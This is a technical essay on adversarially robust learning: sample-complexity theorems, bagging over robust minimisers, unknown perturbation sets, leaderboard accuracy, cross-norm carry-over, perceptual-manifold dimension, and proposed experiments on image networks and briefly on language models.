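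2. The average subset therefore produces a classifier that errs at q/4 or more of the q weak points. No classifier errs at more than q, so at least one subset in 16 must produce one that errs at q/5 or more.
3. A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d (e ≈ 2.718). Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16 (eq/d)^d) subsets.
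4. A classifier trained on an example is right throughout that example's perturbation set, including at the weak point. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore leave out all the examples whose weak points it gets wrong. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so.

Steps 3 and 4 together require

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails for large q. With d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. In general, q can't exceed 60d.

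A fresh test input is like a training example left out at random, so the expected adversarial risk after training on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. With d = 10, about 60,000 examples are enough to guarantee an expected risk of at most 1%. Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat the procedure on many initial stretches of the sample and take another vote, so that the guarantee holds with high probability and not just on average.

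The proof does not depend on the size of U(x). It uses only one weak point per example and relies on training on an example to make the classifier correct at every point in that example's perturbation set. A single robust minimiser has no such guarantee, because its weak points can lie in the perturbation sets of examples outside its training data.

In-class learners work for some classes. Suppose that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, the class contains one that agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection dissent. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that an in-class learner then needs on the order of dk log(k)/ε examples, for any perturbation set. The class on which in-class learners fail has no such k.

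### The number of runs

The vote over all subsets is impossible to compute for realistic samples, but a vote over on the order of d* randomly chosen subsets approximates it well enough. Montasser proves that a learner with access to the class only through the robust minimiser cannot always succeed with fewer than d* runs. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which a learner that makes at most d* − 1 runs has an adversarial risk above 20% with probability at least ⅓, however many training examples it has. With d = 20, it would need more than two million runs, whereas three runs and a majority vote are enough without an attacker.

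The proof relies on pairs of inputs that the learner can't tell apart. In the hard classes, if the learner has found fewer than d* classifiers, there are always two inputs such that each of these classifiers gives the same label to both, but the best classifier labels one + and the other −. The attacker can use one of them against a positive example and the other against a negative one, and the learner can only guess which is which.

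This exponential growth is a worst case. For linear classifiers d* is about d, and for some kinds of neural network it is at most a power of d. The bound also doesn't apply to a learner that can use the structure of the class directly. But even a modest number of runs takes a lot of computation when each one is a full round of adversarial training.

### What the sample bounds leave out

The guarantee is relative to the best classifier in the class, and when the perturbation set is wide, even that classifier may perform poorly. For example, if the attacker is unlimited, a learner can meet the guarantee with a spam filter that lets every message through.

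That extreme case is also very easy to learn. Montasser and colleagues consider an unlimited attacker and a class containing every possible classifier. The class has infinite VC dimension, so without an attacker no number of examples would be enough. Under attack, only "always +" and "always −" are worth considering, and if one of them is perfect, the learner can identify it from a single example. A wider perturbation set can therefore reduce the data a learner needs, because fewer classifiers are worth considering.

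A wider set can also increase the data needed for a particular distribution. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues for data drawn from two round bell curves in p dimensions. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with p, but robust learning needs at least on the order of √p / log p. Going from the 3,072 values of a small colour image to a million values raises this lower bound about tenfold.

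This is consistent with the 2026 theorems, which compare the hardest distributions with and without an attacker. Linear classifiers in p dimensions have a VC dimension of p + 1, so the general bound already allows for a number of examples proportional to p. Ordinary learning needs far fewer on the bell curves because they are an easy case, and the attack removes part of that advantage. Robust learning can therefore need more data than ordinary learning on a particular dataset, even though the worst-case rates are the same.

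The bound is also too loose to be very informative about neural networks. If a network's VC dimension were one million, reducing 60d/m to 1% would take six billion examples, far more than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

Computation may be a greater obstacle than data. Montasser's result gives an efficient learner only if the robust minimiser is efficient. For linear classifiers, earlier work found efficient methods for a broad range of perturbation sets when some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk. For neural networks, adversarial training only approximates the robust minimiser. If the trained network still misclassifies some perturbation of a training example, step 4 of the proof no longer holds. Wider sets tend to make such errors more likely, because there are more perturbations to search. They also make training slower, as with unions of norm balls.

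### When the learner does not know the set

All of this assumes that the learner knows U(x), but nobody can write down a definition of a set such as "images that look the same to a person". *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) replaces the definition with an attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either confirms that the classifier is right on the example's whole perturbation set or returns a point in the set where it is wrong.

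Suppose a classifier labels inputs above a cut-off as + and the rest as −. The cut-off has 1,024 possible values between a − input at 0 and a + input at 1. The attacker can push the two inputs towards each other until only one cut-off separates them, and the learner doesn't know which. Each call to the oracle may reveal only that the proposed cut-off is too high or too low. The learner can halve the remaining range with each call, so it needs about ten calls. Extra training examples don't help, because they all lie at 0 or 1.

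In 2021, Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner can master a class through a perfect attack oracle, for every possible perturbation set, exactly when the class's Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is defined for a learner that sees inputs one at a time, predicts each label and then finds out whether it was right. It is the number of mistakes that the best such learner can't avoid on the worst sequence, provided that some classifier in the class fits all the labels. The dimension is 10 for the 1,024 cut-offs and infinite if the cut-off can be any real number.

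Not knowing the perturbation set can therefore make even an easy class unlearnable, such as cut-offs on a line, which have a VC dimension of only 1. Rounding softens this result, because a cut-off stored as a 32-bit number has at most 2³² values, so the Littlestone dimension is at most 32.

Their simplest method resembles adversarial training. It queries the oracle on each training example, passes every misclassified point to the one-at-a-time learner as a new example, and stops after a full pass without errors. If the class contains a classifier with zero adversarial risk, the method makes at most L corrections, where L is the Littlestone dimension, and needs on the order of L/ε examples. A more elaborate method needs a number of examples that depends only on d and d*, but the number of oracle calls grows exponentially in d and d*. Montasser's bagging reduces the number of calls to L times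 a polynomial in d and d*.

Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect oracle is generally unavailable, since practical attacks can miss errors. They therefore also study a learner that faces an actual attacker and learns of each successful attack and the example's true label. If the class contains a robust classifier, the attacker succeeds at most L times, however it searches. A classifier that stays fixed after training has a weaker guarantee. It can have a low error rate against the attack program used in training, but a different attacker may succeed much more often.

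Sometimes the perturbation set is known, but the only method available is for ordinary, non-robust learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, show how to build a robust learner from that method. The number of times it must run the ordinary learner grows with the logarithm of the number of allowed perturbations per example, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable. In this setting, a wider set therefore increases the computation, but slowly.

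### Competing with a slightly larger set

In tolerant learning, the attacker can move inputs by up to r, but the learner only has to match the best classifier's risk at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. Suppose the lowest adversarial risk in the class is 30% at a radius of 8/255 and 38% at 12/255. With γ = 0.5, a tolerant learner may have a risk of up to 38% + ε at 8/255, whereas the usual goal allows only up to 30% + ε.

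Tolerance no longer improves the general rate, because bagging needs only order d/ε examples without it. Before 2026, tolerance seemed to save a lot of data. The best earlier bound Montasser cites for tolerant learning avoids the factor d*, but it grows with the number of coordinates. For 3,072 coordinates and γ = 0.5, it is more than 3,000 times d/ε, ignoring constants.

Tolerance may still help learners that stay in the class or close to it. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, a tolerant version of the robust minimiser works under extra geometric conditions, and simple "almost proper" (nearly in-class) methods work without them. But in-class learning can fail even with tolerance, including for classes of VC dimension 1.

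### Testing it on real networks

Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether taking a vote among adversarially trained networks would improve generalisation or reduce the loss of robustness that often occurs late in training. An experiment could test this together with the effect of a wider perturbation set.

Researchers could train networks on photographs against three nested perturbation sets, such as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255, one of radius 8/255, and the larger ball together with rotations. For each set, they would vary the number of training images and measure robust accuracy on training and test images with the same strong attack. If accuracy on the training images falls as the set widens, either the best achievable risk has risen or training is failing to find a good network, and a shortage of data isn't the cause. If training accuracy stays high but test accuracy falls further behind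 it, robust learning with the wider set requires more data.

They would then compare a single network, a vote of networks each trained on a random half of the data, and a vote of networks all trained on the full data, using the same total computation for each. The third is a control, because voting might help even when all the networks saw the same examples. The attack would have to target the vote itself. Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, the networks in a vote may share more weak points than exact robust minimisers would. If voting over random halves removes most of the extra gap that appears with wider sets, the 2026 theorems are a useful guide to practice. If the gap remains, adversarial training probably finds networks too far from the exact minimisers that the theorems assume.

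## Does robustness inside the ball carry over to attacks outside it?

Training against one perturbation set gives no guarantee for inputs outside it, but the classifier may still withstand some of them, and experiments can measure how often. Their results are more useful when compared with both the accuracy of an undefended classifier and the accuracy an operator needs. If training raises accuracy under a new kind of attack from 0% to 10%, the network has improved, but the attacker still succeeds nine times out of ten.

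### Current accuracy inside the ball

Robust accuracy inside the standard balls has risen a good deal since 2018, when Mądry and colleagues' network reached 47% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel lists the best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard as of July 2026.

| Data and radius | Untouched images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
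| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All four networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training. Scionis and colleagues did not include these networks among the 30 defences they tested, so their best ℓ∞ figure was lower, at about 68%. Under ℓ∞ attack, the leading networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still misclassify about a fifth of the images they otherwise get right.

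The leaderboard has no entry newer than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different 2024 network first on CIFAR-10. That network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has the same architecture as the MeanSparse leader. The paper's scores come from a shortened test on a quarter of the images and are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, so small gaps near the top are weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

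### Attacks in a different norm

Scionis and colleagues tested every defence against attacks in norms it had not been trained on, using 1,000 test images for each norm. The table averages their CIFAR-10 results by training norm, excluding one ℓ∞-trained network that classified no images correctly under any of these three attacks.

| Trained against | Networks | ℓ1, radius 12 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
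|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 11 | 9.6% | 64.8% | 60.7% |
| ℓ2 | 4 | 33.6% | 73.6% | 37.8% |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 1 | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 | 2 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained networks do well under ℓ2 attacks, even though the ℓ∞ ball doesn't contain the ℓ2 ball used in the test. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the ℓ∞ ball has a radius of only 0.031, a sixteenth of the radius tested. Under ℓ1 attacks, the same networks fail on nine images out of ten. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 12 can change a dozen pixel values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, which is very different from the faint changes across the whole image that the networks saw in training.

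One way to put a number on this is to divide the gain from training on the wrong attack by the gain from training on the right one:

carry-over = (accuracy after other training − undefended accuracy) / (accuracy after direct training − undefended accuracy)

Scionis and colleagues did not test undefended networks, so their results give only upper bounds on carry-over. Robustness from ℓ∞ training carries over by at most 88% to ℓ2 attacks and 19% to ℓ1 attacks. Robustness from ℓ2 training carries over by at most 62% to ℓ∞ attacks and 65% to ℓ1 attacks. These bounds assume that an undefended network scores zero, and the carry-over is lower if it scores above zero.

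These averages mix networks with different architectures and training data, and the ℓ1 figures rely on a single directly trained network. Two networks by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli make a cleaner comparison because both are ResNet-18s. The one trained on ℓ∞ keeps 57.4% under ℓ∞ attacks and 4.4% under ℓ1 attacks. The one trained on ℓ2 keeps 44.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 43.6% under ℓ1 attacks. Compared with training on ℓ2, training on ℓ∞ gains 13 points under ℓ∞ attacks but loses 39 under ℓ1 attacks. In the ℓ0 ranking, which covers the full range of radii, the ℓ2-trained network comes fifth of 20 and the ℓ∞-trained network comes 19th.

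The ℓ2-trained network's lowest accuracy across the three norms is also higher than that of the network by Maini and colleagues, which was trained on all three. The Maini network's lowest accuracy is 36.0%, so its accuracy against the union can't be higher. In 2019, Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% for their best network, using an almost identical ℓ∞ radius but older attacks. The two defences come from different projects, so comparing them isn't a fair test of union training.

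Among the 11 ℓ∞-trained networks in the table, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks correlates with accuracy under ℓ2 attacks (about 0.8) but almost not at all with accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. A higher rank on the ℓ∞ leaderboard is therefore some evidence of robustness to ℓ2 attacks but, in these data, not of robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

The ten ImageNet defences were all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and they fall into two groups. Five keep 32% to 41% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks of radius 40, and 15% to 31% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 3. The other five keep at most 8% under the ℓ1 attacks and 5% under the ℓ2 attacks. The better group also has higher ℓ∞ accuracy, but that doesn't account for the whole difference. Two networks with similar ℓ∞ accuracy, 45.3% and 46.1%, keep 4.8% and 25.6% respectively under ℓ2 attacks. Four of the five networks in the better group come from two projects on training newer architectures,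 which may be part of the reason.

All these attacks make limited changes to pixel values. Robustness seems to carry over less well to rotations, since Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network failed on more than 90% of images when the attacker chose rotations instead of noise.

### Confident answers to noise

An attacker who needs no original photograph can use images outside the ball. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study how networks respond to such images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9, and they collect samples from this set.

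1. Start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image in the direction that raises the probability of the class, keeping all values between 0 and 1.
3. Stop once the probability exceeds 0.9, and keep the result.

They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary. Let λ₁, …, λ_D be the variances of the samples along their D principal directions. The first measure is

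participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18 = 2. The ratio ranges from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to 3,072, when it is equal in all 3,072 directions. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. When the dimension is high, it needs far more samples than anyone can collect, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

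| CIFAR-10, one class | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Undefended network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The paper's opening figure mixes the two measures when it compares 3,060 with 20. The gap is just as striking when both numbers are participation ratios. On ImageNet, the ratio is above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an undefended network and about 20 for natural images.

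Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The set of images that strongly match "a photo of a bedroom" has about the same dimension as the set that matches a meaningless string of letters, and samples from both look like noise. However, their threshold for a match was a similarity of 0.6, and real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 for simple descriptions, so the set leaves out typical photographs of bedrooms.

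Their explanation of adversarial examples is geometric. If the set for "cat" nearly fills the space of possible images, then every picture of a dog has a member of it close by. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random among images with D = 3,072 values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

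(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − r)²

where r is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values, for every direction in which the ellipsoid has no width. It is 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. In their simulation, the total falls from about 500 for low dimensions to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072.

A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, whereas changes inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The toy model therefore gets the direction of the effect right, but its adversarial examples are farther away than real ones.

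The geometric account predicts that networks with higher robust accuracy have lower-dimensional sets, and that lower-dimensional sets are farther from noise. Salvatore and colleagues found both correlations across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The average squared distance ranged from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest, compared with about 512 between two random images. The correlation between robust accuracy and dimension also held among robust ImageNet networks.

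Robustness inside the ball carries over to some extent even to inputs that start as noise, because they must be changed much more before a robust network classifies them confidently. But a large enough change still produces a confident answer, usually for an image that looks like noise to a person. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its samples were recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios (80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses) were recognisable.

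A few recognisable samples don't show that a robust network sorts images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests four ImageNet networks trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and 17 others from the leaderboard.

### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that no network can be robust unless the dimension of its sets falls to something like the human level. Their evidence is correlational. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce this dimension, so the experiment doesn't test whether reducing it makes a network robust. Adversarial training might change both dimension and robustness without either causing the other.

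Confidence is one possible confounder. Robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 leaves out most of those images. Dividing all of a network's scores by two changes neither its answers nor its true robust accuracy, but fewer images then reach a probability of 0.9. The search has to move noise further to find them, which would probably lower the measured dimension. A low dimension at a fixed threshold therefore does not guarantee robustness.

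The sampling method also links the two predictions. If a tiny change makes a network confident, the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so the participation ratio is close to 3,072 because the distance is short. The second correlation therefore adds less independent support than it seems to, although becoming confident after such a small change to noise is still a real weakness in a network.

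Strictly speaking, every non-empty set of images above the threshold has all 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or undefended. This is because a network's probabilities vary continuously with its input, so an image above the threshold stays above it after any sufficiently small change. The two measures describe how the samples spread out, which depends on the sampling method.

Networks on a leaderboard aren't independent observations, since some of them build on others. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* excluded seven of the 24 top ImageNet entries because they were identical or closely related to networks already in the study. With only 18 networks, a few groups of related networks could make a correlation look more certain than it is.

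### Bounding the risk for a different attack set

For some simpler models, an operator can bound the risk under one attack set after training with another. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove such bounds for support vector regression, which predicts a number y from an input u. The model returns a band of values, and it is wrong if y lies outside the band:

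|y − (w·u + b)| > γ

Training fits the weights w, the constant b and the half-width γ by minimising the sum of the half-width, a penalty on large weights, and a penalty for each training example outside the band, proportional to how far outside it lies. To make the model more robust, training can include a finite number of perturbed copies of each example and penalise the worst copy.

The operator then names an attack set A, which may be much larger than the set of copies used in training. The adversarial risk is the probability that some point in A around a fresh example lies outside the band. Campi and colleagues bound this risk from above and below for any A that contains the training perturbations, and their bounds also cover models trained without perturbations.

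Suppose the prediction is 2u and γ = 1, and the errors y − 2u on fresh examples are uniform between −1.25 and 1.25. Without an attack, the model is wrong 20% of the time. An attacker who can shift u by up to 0.1 can change the error by up to 0.2. This puts every example with an absolute error above 0.8 at risk, so the adversarial risk is 36%. With shifts of up to 0.3, it is 68%. An operator who trained with shifts of up to 0.1 may want to know the risk at 0.3.

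In this example the distribution of errors is known, which is rarely true in practice. Campi and colleagues instead derive the bounds from a statistic computed on the training data, the adversarial complexity, so they need no separate test data. They assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that y has a probability density given u.

The bounds measure how well robustness carries over but don't improve it. The lower bound can reveal that a model is fragile under A, but the operator has to think of A in advance, so the analysis doesn't cover attacks nobody anticipated. The theory also covers other support vector methods and a wider family of optimisation problems, but it applies to their exact solutions. Adversarial training of a neural network only approximates a solution, so the bounds don't transfer directly to the image networks above.

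### An experiment on carry-over

Most evidence on whether robustness carries over comes from networks that differ in many ways at once. A better experiment would train networks with the same architecture, data and amount of computation, and vary only the attack used in training. One group would have no adversarial training, and others would train on ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes at several radii. Each group would contain several networks with different random starting weights.

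A separate team would choose the test attacks after training, so that nobody could prepare for them. It might use rotations, colour changes, objects covering part of the picture, or combinations of these, with searches adapted to each network. People would label a sample of the attacked images, and the team would set each attack to the highest strength at which, say, 95% of the labels stay the same. Otherwise an attack might change an image's true class, and the network would lose points for classifying it correctly.

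The researchers would also train some networks directly on each test attack, to calculate the carry-over against a measured undefended baseline. Suppose an undefended network keeps 5% accuracy under a new attack, an ℓ∞-trained one 20% and a directly trained one 65%. ℓ∞ training then gains 15 points and direct training gains 60, so the carry-over is 15/60, or 25%. If the figure were high for most of the unforeseen attacks and rose with ℓ∞ accuracy, work inside the ball would be worthwhile even for defenders whose attackers are not confined to it. If it stayed near zero for rotations and colour changes, further gains on the leaderboard would help those defenders little.

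The same laboratory could test the geometric hypothesis by adding a penalty on the participation ratio during ordinary training. In a control group, it would rescale the networks' scores to lower the measured dimension by the same amount without changing any answers. If the penalised networks became more robust and the control group did not, that would be evidence of a causal link.

Language models need a separate version of this test. Salvatore and colleagues expect that a model would confidently predict any given word after an enormous number of different gibberish texts. A defender can train the model on the worst points in a ball around the word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Most points in the ball correspond to no actual word, and swapping one word for another can move the embedding well outside it. Any protection this training gives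 against attacks written in real text is therefore a form of carry-over.

To measure whether robustness carries over, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with perturbed embeddings and one without, and test both on text attacks chosen after training. They would also have to count how often each model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would withstand every attack.
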